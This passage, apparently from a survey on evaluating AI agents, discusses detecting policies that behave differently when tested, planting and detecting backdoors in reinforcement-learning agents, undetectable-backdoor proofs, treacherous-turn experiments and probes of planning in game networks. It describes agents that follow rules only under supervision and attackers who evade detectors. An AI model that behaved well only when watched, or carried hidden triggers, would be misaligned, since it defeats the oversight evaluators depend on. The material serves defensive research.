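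Cues are worth testing in both directions, by adding them one at a time to a live setting and removing them one at a time from the full test. If a robot slows only when both the beacon is on and the floor is clean, adding either cue to a live setting has no effect, but removing either from the full test does. If either cue is enough by itself, adding one has an effect, but removing one does not. With ten suspected cues, testing both directions takes 20 comparisons with the two starting conditions, whereas trying every combination takes 1,024. The shorter method would still miss a robot that responds to at least two of three cues, because neither adding one cue to the live setting nor removing one from the full test would change its behaviour.

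Test inputs should also match live ones as closely as possible, including their order and timing. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment meant to teach simulated agents which objects were edible. Food and poison always alternated, so the agents evolved to do the opposite of whatever had worked last time and ignored the objects. Randomising the order solved the problem. A robot could learn a similar regularity if inspections always followed a restart. Training a classifier to tell test recordings from live ones can reveal such differences. If it succeeds, the recordings contain a cue that a policy could also use.

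Matching test inputs to live ones doesn't catch behaviour that passes by luck, as Ofria found, so evaluators also need to measure the same behaviour in live use. Suppose the warehouse robot breaks the speed rule in none of 3,000 test rollouts and in 12 of 3,000 comparable live ones. If the true rate were the same in both, each violation would be equally likely to fall in either group, and the chance of all 12 being live would be 1 in 4,096. The monitoring must not create a new cue that the robot is being watched, so ordinary security footage is better than a second inspector with a beacon. With white-box access, an evaluator can also look for internal signs that the network recognises the test environment.

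### Sensitivity to testing or ordinary failure

A difference between test and live behaviour doesn't prove that the system is responding to being tested. It may just handle unfamiliar inputs badly. Opryshko and colleagues pretrained their agents only on a grid with a supervisor. A grid without one was therefore both unsupervised and new, and what the agents had learned carried over imperfectly.

The evaluator could separate the two by varying testing and unfamiliarity independently, running both inspections and ordinary deliveries in the robot's usual aisles and in a strange hall. If the robot is sensitive to inspection, it will slow for people during inspections in either place, whereas if it is confused by new surroundings, its driving will change in the hall whether or not anyone is inspecting it. If the evaluator suspects a particular object, such as the beacon, the control should be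 an equally unfamiliar object unrelated to inspections, such as a radio that transmits on another frequency.

The kind of change also helps distinguish sensitivity to testing from ordinary failure. A system that is sensitive to testing usually scores better when tested and remains competent in both settings. The robot passes people slowly during inspections and quickly at other times, but it delivers its crates either way. Ordinary failure more often looks like hesitation, collisions or missed deliveries, and it doesn't tend to improve the test result. This is only a rough guide, because a confused robot may slow down everywhere and so pass a speed test by accident.

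The error rate of these comparisons is hard to measure because nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary policy. Researchers can avoid this problem by training agents to turn against a supervisor, then checking whether a test detects them.

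## Agents with a hidden behaviour planted in them

Researchers can measure a detector's error rate if they plant the hidden behaviour themselves. They train some agents to act differently when a particular input (the *trigger*) appears and train others normally, then count how often the detector confuses the two. Security researchers call the planted behaviour a *backdoor* or *Trojan*. Most study it because a customer might buy a trained agent from a dishonest supplier, but one group has used the technique to build agents that act against their supervisor.

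### A turn against the supervisor

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates with people while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough. Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to produce one in a small game that Stuart Armstrong had proposed and Michaël Trazzi had programmed. The agent earns hearts by collecting coins for a shopkeeper. It can also take free hearts from a machine, but it loses the equivalent of 100 hearts if it does so while the shopkeeper is alive. For the first 100 of the game's 200 steps, the agent has a bow that misses the shopkeeper half the time, and it loses 10 hearts for each miss. It then gets a bow that never misses. The most rewarding strategy is to work until the second bow arrives, then shoot the shopkeeper and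 use the machine.

Trazzi's own agent learned to do this with tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each action in each situation. Because the game always began the same way, the agent could memorise one sequence of moves, and it failed completely if its starting position changed. Its turn is therefore no evidence of planning. The turn isn't deception either, because the penalties depend on the agent's actions, regardless of what anyone concludes about its intentions. For example, collecting coins early on earns hearts whether or not it reassures the shopkeeper.

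Ashcraft and colleagues then tried deep reinforcement learning. They randomised the positions of the agent and the objects to prevent memorising, and adjusted the rewards so that turning against the shopkeeper would earn more than continuing to work. Their neural networks never learned to do so. Once an agent could collect coins, it stopped exploring alternatives. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) also reports that no treacherous turn arose naturally, but some of the same researchers did that work, so it is not independent confirmation. The failure of Ashcraft's agents to find the turn is weak evidence about agents that explore better.

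To plant the behaviour, the researchers next trained an agent in eight copies of the game in parallel. In four, it never had the better bow and earned reward only for the coin task. In the other four, it had the bow from the start and earned reward only for shooting the shopkeeper and taking free hearts. They trained a second agent in the same way, but only from starting positions where the free hearts were worth more than the coins. They trained a third agent to imitate a hand-written script. Each agent then played 100 episodes in each of three conditions, including one in which it received the better bow halfway through.

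| Agent | Success without the bow | Success with the bow from the start | Success with the bow arriving halfway | Reward with the bow arriving halfway | Average of its rewards in the other two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 100% | 100% | 88% | 15.5 | 19.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, restricted starts | 100% | 97% | 75% | 20.4 | 28.8 |
| Imitation | 100% | 98% | 89% | 23.9 | 28.3 |
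| Hand-written script | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28.9 | 30.3 |

The two agents trained by reinforcement learning had never received the bow partway through an episode, so their success rates of 88% and 75% show that the separately trained behaviours combined fairly well. But an episode counted as a success if the agent shot at the shopkeeper only after getting the better bow, however badly it played afterwards. The last column roughly estimates what each agent would have earned if it had played each half of the episode as well as it played the corresponding full episodes. The trained agents earned 16% to 29% less than that, compared with 5% less for the script.

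Ashcraft and colleagues call the planted behaviour indistinguishable from the product of a true treacherous turn. That may be true in these three conditions, but other conditions could distinguish the two. For example, researchers could remove the heart machine before giving the agent the better bow. An agent that plans would then have no reason to shoot, while one that had learned to shoot whenever it holds the bow would probably still shoot.

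### Hidden from whom?

Ashcraft and colleagues also trained agents in the absent-supervisor grid, where an agent loses points for taking the short route only if a supervisor is present. The agents took the long route in every supervised episode and the short route in every unsupervised one. The researchers describe this as a planted backdoor, but they used the grid's normal 50% chance of a supervisor, and its reward already favours switching routes depending on whether a supervisor is present.

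The behaviour would be hidden from a tester who ran only supervised episodes, but not from anyone who had read the reward formula. A dishonest supplier and a careless designer could produce identical networks, so whether we call such a policy backdoored depends partly on what the people involved know.

Deep reinforcement learning probably succeeded here because the agent met both conditions from the start of training and only had to choose a route in each. In the shopkeeper game, the agent would have had to give up a task it had mastered and try a long sequence of actions, some of which usually brought penalties. The warehouse robot's situation is more like the grid agent's. Its beacon was on in some training rollouts and off in others, so a policy that switched behaviour with the beacon would have been easy to learn.

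### Searching for inputs that make a policy fail

One way to detect a backdoor is to search for its trigger. PolicyCleanse (2023) does this in two-player games. It trains a second network to play against the suspect policy and rewards that network when the policy does badly. If some sequence of the network's moves reliably makes the policy fail, PolicyCleanse flags those moves as a trigger.

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, replace the second network with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method common in game-playing programs. The program tries sequences of opponent moves in a simulator and scores each by

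Σ γ^(t−1) × (−r_t)

where r_t is the suspect policy's reward at step t and γ makes later steps count for less. A high score means that the suspect did badly. The program divides its effort between trying moves at random and trying variations on the most damaging move so far, then replays the best candidates to check that they work reliably. It needs a simulator but no access to the policy's weights.

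Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated robots racing an opponent to a goal and on a controller for a mobile phone network. They ran each method with 500 random seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed, and counted how often it found at least one working trigger.

| Suspect policy | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Four-legged "ant" robot | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
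| Network controller, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network controller, trigger works fairly often | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network controller, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Tree search helps most when the trigger is unreliable. For the ant robot, random moves found a trigger almost as often as PolicyCleanse did, so that row is an easy test. The comparison also depends on the search budget. PolicyCleanse's original evaluation reported about 80% on the humanoid, but it used 3,000 episodes.

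Plan2Cleanse reported no triggers in policies without a backdoor, but this is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate if few such policies were tested. With no false alarms in ten policies, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. A search can also find a weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that networks often develop such "natural Trojans" by learning shortcuts from their training data. An evaluator would want to know about those too, but finding one isn't evidence of sabotage.

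### Watching for unusual actions

Other detectors monitor the policy while it runs. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, use the probabilities that a policy assigns to its possible actions. From clean runs, they calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each action's probability. They then score every later step by how far the probabilities p have drifted:

drift = ½ Σ ((p − μ)/σ)²

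The sum runs over the actions. If a policy normally gives "fire" a probability of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05, then a step where it gives 0.50 adds ½ × 4² = 8 to the score. The detector combines the average drift in a run with the share of steps where the drift is very unusual, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds that of 95% of clean runs. About one clean run in twenty will therefore cause a false alarm, if conditions stay the same.

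Researchers usually compare detectors like this one by *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. BehaviorGuard had an AUC above 0.90 on each of the Atari games tested.

Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor leaves traces in the action probabilities even when its trigger is absent, because the policy must remain able to switch behaviour. In the Atari game Breakout, backdoored policies had more widely spread drift scores than clean ones, but in a two-player sumo game their scores were more tightly clustered. An evaluator would therefore have to work out which pattern to expect in each new setting.

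BehaviorGuard doesn't use rewards, which is useful because some backdoors barely affect them. Yu and colleagues tested it against an attack of this kind, replacing suspicious actions with typical ones. This restored performance to the clean level, while two earlier methods, BIRD and SHINE, recovered 64% and 72% of the loss. BehaviorGuard's main weakness is that it needs a record of clean behaviour, which goes out of date when the policy is updated or faces new opponents. Yu and colleagues also haven't tested it against attackers who deliberately keep the drift from clean behaviour small.

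*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) checks each step as it happens. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, to 20,000 episodes of the suspect policy in a clean environment. The uncertainty is low for combinations of observation and action that resemble those episodes and high for unfamiliar ones. The model needs a complete episode, so the program adds different endings from recorded episodes to the steps so far. It then averages the current step's uncertainty across these versions, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the values.

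PolicyGuard's mean AUC was 0.856 on three Atari games with visual triggers and 0.859 on four two-player games where the opponent's moves were the trigger. Guo and Huang also tried backdoors made of a separate program and an if-statement that switches to it, much like the warehouse robot's speed limiter. PolicyGuard scored 0.878 on these, while PolicyCleanse dropped to 0.503 in the same games, probably because a hard-coded switch provides no signal to guide a search towards the trigger. An evaluator with access to the source code could just look for the if-statement.

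A detector with an AUC of around 0.85 can still raise many false alarms. Against a newer attack in the game Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75.3% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10.1% of normal ones. If one step in 100 were triggered, then in 10,000 steps it would catch about 75 of the 100 triggered steps and flag about 1,000 normal ones, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. An evaluator could use those alarms to choose which recordings to review, but a robot that stopped at every alarm would be useless.

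Guo and Huang tested an attacker who knows about the detector and chooses malicious actions meant to score as normal. In two games, the backdoor didn't take hold when 40% or less of the training data was poisoned. When more was poisoned, the backdoor worked, but the policy's ordinary performance fell and its uncertainty score rose well above normal. These results are encouraging, but the test covers only one way of evading the detector.

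### Reading the weights

With white-box access, a detector can examine a network without running it. The US intelligence research agency IARPA organised a large series of tests of this kind in its TrojAI programme, which started in 2019. In most rounds, teams received labelled examples of clean and backdoored networks, built detectors, and submitted them for testing on other networks. Reese and colleagues analysed three rounds with reinforcement learning policies:

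| Task | Behaviour when triggered | Policies | Detectors | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a grid with randomly placed lava | Walks into the lava | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Remember an object and go to its match | Goes to the wrong object | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Drive a wheeled robot to a target | Drives at an obstacle | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

These averages include only detectors that met a minimum standard, so a typical submission would have done worse. Detectors also made more mistakes on policies that were better at their ordinary task. In the driving round, they correctly classified 93.9% of policies with a success rate below 98.5% in one of the test environments, and 84.5% of those with a higher rate. A competent attacker would presumably supply a policy with the higher success rate.

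Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) got good results with a simple method in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. They treat each weight as a separate measurement, keep the 1,000 that best distinguish the labelled examples, and train a logistic regression on them. The method reached an AUC of 1.00 in an earlier reinforcement learning round and 0.89 in the lava round.

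Huster and colleagues also found that, for image classifiers trained from random starting weights, sorting the weights within each layer by size raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one task and from 0.44 to 0.90 on another. Sorting removes the effect of the order of the units. This result makes it more plausible that Rajcic and Søgaard's classifier was the reason they could not tell from raw weights which task a network had learned.

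The classifier generally needs about 50 labelled networks with the same architecture, and the network being tested has to resemble them. In an object-detection round where the triggers differed between the training and test networks, its AUC was 0.52. Huster and colleagues suspect that backdoors are harder to detect in networks with a lot of spare capacity, because detection worked better on simpler models in one language task. If so, detection may be harder in large robot policies than in the TrojAI policies, which were mostly small networks for simple simulated tasks. In an October 2024 round with large language models, detectors scored below 0.6.

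### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

The detectors described so far faced backdoors that nobody had designed to withstand every possible test. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that such backdoors can exist in classifiers. In their sense, a backdoor is *undetectable* if every efficient test D satisfies

|Pr(D flags the clean model) − Pr(D flags the backdoored model)| ≤ negl(n)

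Here n is a security parameter, such as the length of a secret key. A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. In other words, no practical test does noticeably better than guessing.

They prove two versions of the result:

- **Black-box access.** A dishonest trainer can turn any classifier into a backdoored one that testers cannot distinguish from the original by trying inputs. The construction uses digital signatures. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature, so finding a trigger without the key is as hard as forging one. As *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes, this requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.
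- **White-box access.** For certain learning methods based on random features, the backdoor stays undetectable even if testers see the weights and the training data. The attacker needs to control only the random numbers used in training. For one such method, random Fourier features, the proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard to solve, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains.

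The white-box version is much narrower. It applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. A later paper, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, goes further and presents backdoors that no test can detect, however much computing power it uses. Another later construction covers language models, but it relies on a cryptographic technique that is still far too slow for practical use.

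The theorem is about classifiers, but a policy that picks one of several actions from an observation has the same form. The black-box construction should therefore carry over if observations can hold a signature and the attacker can control them. A camera image could easily contain one, but a few noisy distance readings probably couldn't. The white-box proof doesn't cover deep networks trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Even a perfect benchmark record doesn't let an evaluator rule out a backdoor from a sufficiently skilled supplier. Someone could still notice the misbehaviour once the trigger appears, so monitoring the agent in use is still worthwhile.

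It also gives little reason to think that behaviour learned by accident is undetectable, since ordinary training doesn't involve a secret key. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If the attacker's training procedure can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, so it doesn't show how to discover a backdoor. It also doesn't directly cover robots that learn from rewards, but similar reasoning suggests that if a robot found a rule by trial and error, someone with the same simulator and reward can find it again.

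### Strategies that nobody planted

Most of the behaviours planted in these benchmarks make an agent fail at its job, and usually a single compact pattern triggers them. The warehouse robot's speeding instead raises its reward and occurs whenever the beacon is off, which is most of the time.

Plan2Cleanse's standard search would look in the wrong place, because it targets situations where the robot loses points, and this robot earns the most points when nobody is inspecting it. However, Chen and colleagues allow the evaluator to replace the reward with another measure of harm, so the evaluator has to know what harm to look for but not what causes it. A search for conditions in which the robot passes people at high speed would probably succeed almost immediately, if the simulator lets the search switch the beacon off.

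BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard have a more basic problem, because they need examples of clean behaviour and this robot has never had a clean version. An evaluator could instead check whether ordinary deliveries look unusual compared with recordings of inspections. The two might differ for innocent reasons, such as lighting, so the evaluator would still need to change one condition at a time.

To create labelled examples for the weight classifier, the evaluator could train 25 robots that lose points for speeding past people at any time and 25 that lose them only when the beacon is on. If the absent-supervisor result carries over, most of the second group would learn to speed past people only when the beacon is off. These robots would also make a more relevant benchmark than agents trained to fail, because their hidden behaviour raises their score. The published tests of these detectors don't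 include such agents.

A learned strategy might also depend on a combination of weak cues, such as the beacon, a clean floor and the time of day. The TrojAI driving round came closest to testing this, since its trigger was the way other objects moved around the robot. The detectors did well, but their designers had labelled examples of similar backdoors. A classifier built from 50 robots trained to respond to a beacon could easily miss a robot that relies on the floor and the time of day, just as Huster and colleagues' classifier failed when the triggers changed.

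## Finding plans and goals inside game-playing networks

The weight classifiers in the TrojAI rounds sorted networks into clean and backdoored without showing what the networks were computing. To find out whether the warehouse robot plans, and towards what, an evaluator has to look for the plan itself. Researchers have made good progress on this with three networks that play games. One pushes boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban, one plays chess, and one runs through mazes to find cheese. In a game, a plan is a sequence of legal moves, so researchers at least know what to look for.

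### Reading a fact and testing whether the network uses it

To build a linear probe, a researcher runs the policy many times, records its activations and labels each recording with the fact of interest, such as whether the beacon was on. The probe then gives every possible answer k a score

score_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights fitted to the labelled recordings. The probe's prediction is the answer with the highest score.

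A probe can predict a fact well even if the network hasn't computed it. For example, a lit beacon might be obvious enough in the camera image for a classifier to detect it directly. Researchers check for this by training a second probe, the baseline, on either the raw observation or the activations of a network with random weights. Only the difference in how well the two probes predict is evidence about what the network learned.

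Even a large difference doesn't show that the network *uses* the fact. The robot's activations could encode the floor's colour even if nothing in the later layers depends on it. Testing for use requires a causal intervention. *Ablation* sets some activations to zero. *Activation patching* replaces them with values recorded in a different run. If copying one layer's activations from a beacon-off run into a beacon-on run makes the robot speed up, those activations carried information that affects its driving. *Steering* adds a chosen list of numbers to the activations, often the probe's own weights w_k, to make the network behave more as if a fact were true. Any large disturbance can change behaviour, so steering also needs a control, usually a random list of about the same size.

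### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a DRC agent, whose memory has the same layout as the board. In each of its three layers, every square of the 8-by-8 grid has 32 activations, which the network updates three times before each move. Each update is called a *tick*. The agent learned by trial and error, without a built-in world model. Earlier work had found that DRC agents behave as if they plan. For example, they solve more levels if they have to wait before moving.

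Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

They looked for the plans with probes, watched how the decoded plans developed, and then edited them to see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

The probes predict two concepts for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers could label a square only after the episode ended, because the labels describe what the agent went on to do. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. The basic probe takes as input only the 32 activations that belong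 to a square, so it has 160 weights. Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, a probe that always gave it would seem accurate, so the researchers used macro F1, which gives all five answers equal weight.

The probes did far better than baseline probes that saw the raw board. Sokoban has no chance events, so a powerful enough classifier could work out much of what the agent will do from the board alone. A linear probe is too simple to do this, so its success suggests that the network has already computed the predictions. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network stores its prediction about a square in that square's activations. When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, although an arrow is sometimes missing.

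The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mostly from selected examples. In one, the arrows first trace a route that turns out to be blocked, then change to a longer one. In another, the agent switches the targets it plans to push two boxes towards. Bush and colleagues also held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores rose over those ticks, which the researchers interpret as the plan improving. But the score compares the plan with what the agent later did, so the rise shows that the plan came closer to the eventual route, not that the route was better. Copies of the agent saved during training give some support to the researchers' interpretation, because those whose plans the probes could read more accurately also solved more extra levels when given five steps to wait.

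To test whether the plans influence the agent's behavior, Bush and colleagues built 25 levels of each of two types, then rotated and reflected them to make 200 of each. In one type, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. In the other, three boxes are next to targets and the agent can push the fourth along a short route or a long one. The agent normally takes the short route in both. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

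| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 98.8% success rate is the most striking result, but its control is poor. Directions from five random probes succeeded in 27.8% of levels on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one of the five must have succeeded in roughly two thirds of the levels or more. A strong enough disturbance on the short path can probably make the agent avoid that path, whatever the disturbance represents. The result for the box's route in the third layer is more convincing despite its lower success rate, because random directions almost never worked there.

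These results are strong evidence against a simple learned response to cues. A policy that mapped the board directly to the next move would not need predictions about distant squares, and editing those predictions would not change its route. The results are less informative about agents in general. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

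### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of the missing evidence about evaluation. The researchers studied another DRC agent, trained on 10-by-10 boards, and could read its plan without a probe. The network has 96 *channels*, each a map of the board with one activation per square. The researchers inspected all of them and classified 59 as *path channels*. A typical path channel is active on the squares where a box will move right, and others mark moves in other directions or moves by the agent itself. Some hold moves planned for later, so the plan can include two boxes crossing the same square in different directions at different times.

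To check this classification, they stopped selected channels from carrying information from one step to the next. Doing this to all the path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since blocking a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

They also edited activations to make the agent choose a different next move:

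| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels for box moves | 86.3% |
| Directions from a probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Channels for agent moves | 53.2% |
| Directions from a probe for agent moves | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a "predictive, not causal" representation, because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This conclusion is too strong for box moves, where the probe did almost as well as the channels. The gap is large for agent moves, so an evaluator who relied on the probe alone could easily conclude that the agent's planned route has little effect on its movements.

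Because the plan is stored so plainly, the researchers could trace how the network's weights construct it:

1. Filters that detect boxes and targets activate path channels on nearby squares.
2. Other weights extend each path about one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so paths turn mainly when they can't continue.
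3. Walls and targets add negative values, which stop the path from growing further.
4. The weights that extend paths also carry negative values along them, erasing a path that has run into trouble.
5. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

Suppose a box can go right into a dead end or down towards a target. The network extends a path to the right until it reaches the wall, where the path picks up a negative value. This value travels back along the corridor, erasing the path, until "right" is so weak on the box's square that "down" suppresses it. This is a form of backtracking, and it meets the second condition for planning much more clearly than a few examples of changing arrows do.

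Interventions on the weights support this account. When the researchers cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, sixteen times the area of its training boards. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random seeds.

The extension weights encode which square a move leads to, so they form part of a world model. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this agent because it takes no goal as input.

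Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that itself pursues goals by internal reasoning. They point to a small difference between its internal values and its reward. Training deducts 0.1 points per step, but the path channels contain no measure of a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because the two growing ends of a short path meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The label is reasonable in a narrow sense, since the network does search for a way to bring about an outcome. But the search depends on filters that detect targets, so the outcome is more or less built into the weights. The study gives no evidence that the agent could direct the same search at another goal.

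### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network processes each position once and gives a probability for each legal move, yet it still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Like the Sokoban agent, it keeps separate activations for each square.

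The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded the puzzles that Leela got wrong and those that a weaker network could solve, since the latter probably don't require looking ahead. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook's move is the *third move*, counting both players, and h4 is its target square.

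For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered copy of the position, for example by removing one piece. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position while replacing its activations with those from the altered position, one square and one layer at a time. They measured how much each replacement changed the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a move with probability p.

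Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any of 61 other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, averaged 0.55, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 37%. The important information was on the altered square in the early layers, on the third move's target in the middle layers, and on the first move's target at the end.

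One *attention head*, a component that copies information between squares, accounts for part of this movement. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the single number that controls how much this head copies from the third move's target to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the log odds by over 1.5, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so this head can't be the only route.

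Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. The researchers blocked the information leaving the third move's target, but only in heads for the type of piece due to arrive there. In puzzles with longer continuations, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, whereas blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to work out what a piece would do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

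A probe on Leela's network predicted the target square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained copy. Both this result and the patching results come from a selected set of puzzles rather than ordinary chess positions. The set includes only hard puzzles that Leela solves, and in 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. This was true of 47% of the puzzles before selection, and the effects were weaker in puzzles without this feature.

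A network that has memorised a very large number of patterns might produce similar results. A strong player can recognise that a rook on h4 would give mate without working through the moves, and h4 would still be the square that matters. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments and found evidence both for and against look-ahead. The network's mechanisms depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent captured a sacrificed piece and the third move went to a different square, particularly if checkmate followed. When all three moves went to different squares, no head stood out. The network therefore seems more likely to be using specialised tricks than a general method.

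However, the same head seemed to do the same job for the fifth and seventh moves when they fitted the same pattern. The network also seemed to compare lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues hadn't tested. Cruz selected 609 positions where Leela gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the third move's target square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other, as expected if the network chose the first move partly for what it led to. The seventh move seemed to be about as far ahead as the network looked, since probes could predict it only slightly better than in an untrained network. Cruz acknowledges that we can't tell from these results whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

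Probes could predict the opponent's replies, but this doesn't show that the network uses those predictions. Patching the squares involved in the replies had no clear effect unless one of the player's own moves used the same square. The network may ignore the predictions or use them in a way that patching one square at a time doesn't detect.

### When the network finds the right move and plays another

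Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that, at least for Leela, an evaluator who finds a planning mechanism cannot safely assume that it determines what the system does. They switched off all the layers after a chosen point and recorded which move the network would then have played. Sometimes a middle layer produced the winning move, even an immediate checkmate, and the later layers replaced it with a worse one.

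They applied the earlier study's selection criteria and found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They then repeated the patching, the attention experiment and the probes. The forgotten puzzles showed the same patterns with somewhat smaller effects, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. This replicates the main results of Jenner and colleagues and rules out failed look-ahead as the explanation for the mistakes.

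Sandmann and colleagues think the late layers are biased toward safe play. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% of them the network chose a quiet move instead. To test the idea, they steered the second-to-last layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes, but it may overstate how much. In a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. In the latter group, there was no correct look-ahead result to override, so part of the benefit probably comes from making the network favor bold moves, which are usually right in puzzles.

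The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes either. Leela is trained to imitate the results of a search, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The preference for safety probably helped in ordinary games and carried over to positions where it was harmful.

A competing habit is enough to explain why Leela's internal answer differed from its output. We might expect the same difference in a system that hides what it knows, but Leela had no incentive to hide a winning move. If a probe showed that the warehouse robot had identified the safe speed, and the robot then drove faster, the evaluator would have to rule out a competing habit before concluding that the robot was deceptive.

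### The cheese in the maze

Chess and Sokoban networks plan toward goals that researchers already know. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the goal itself, in a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within the top-right 5-by-5 corner. When it is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner.

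In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverge, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model based on three distances predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, so the choice isn't random. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, so cheese that is nearby in a straight line seems to attract the agent even if the path there is long.

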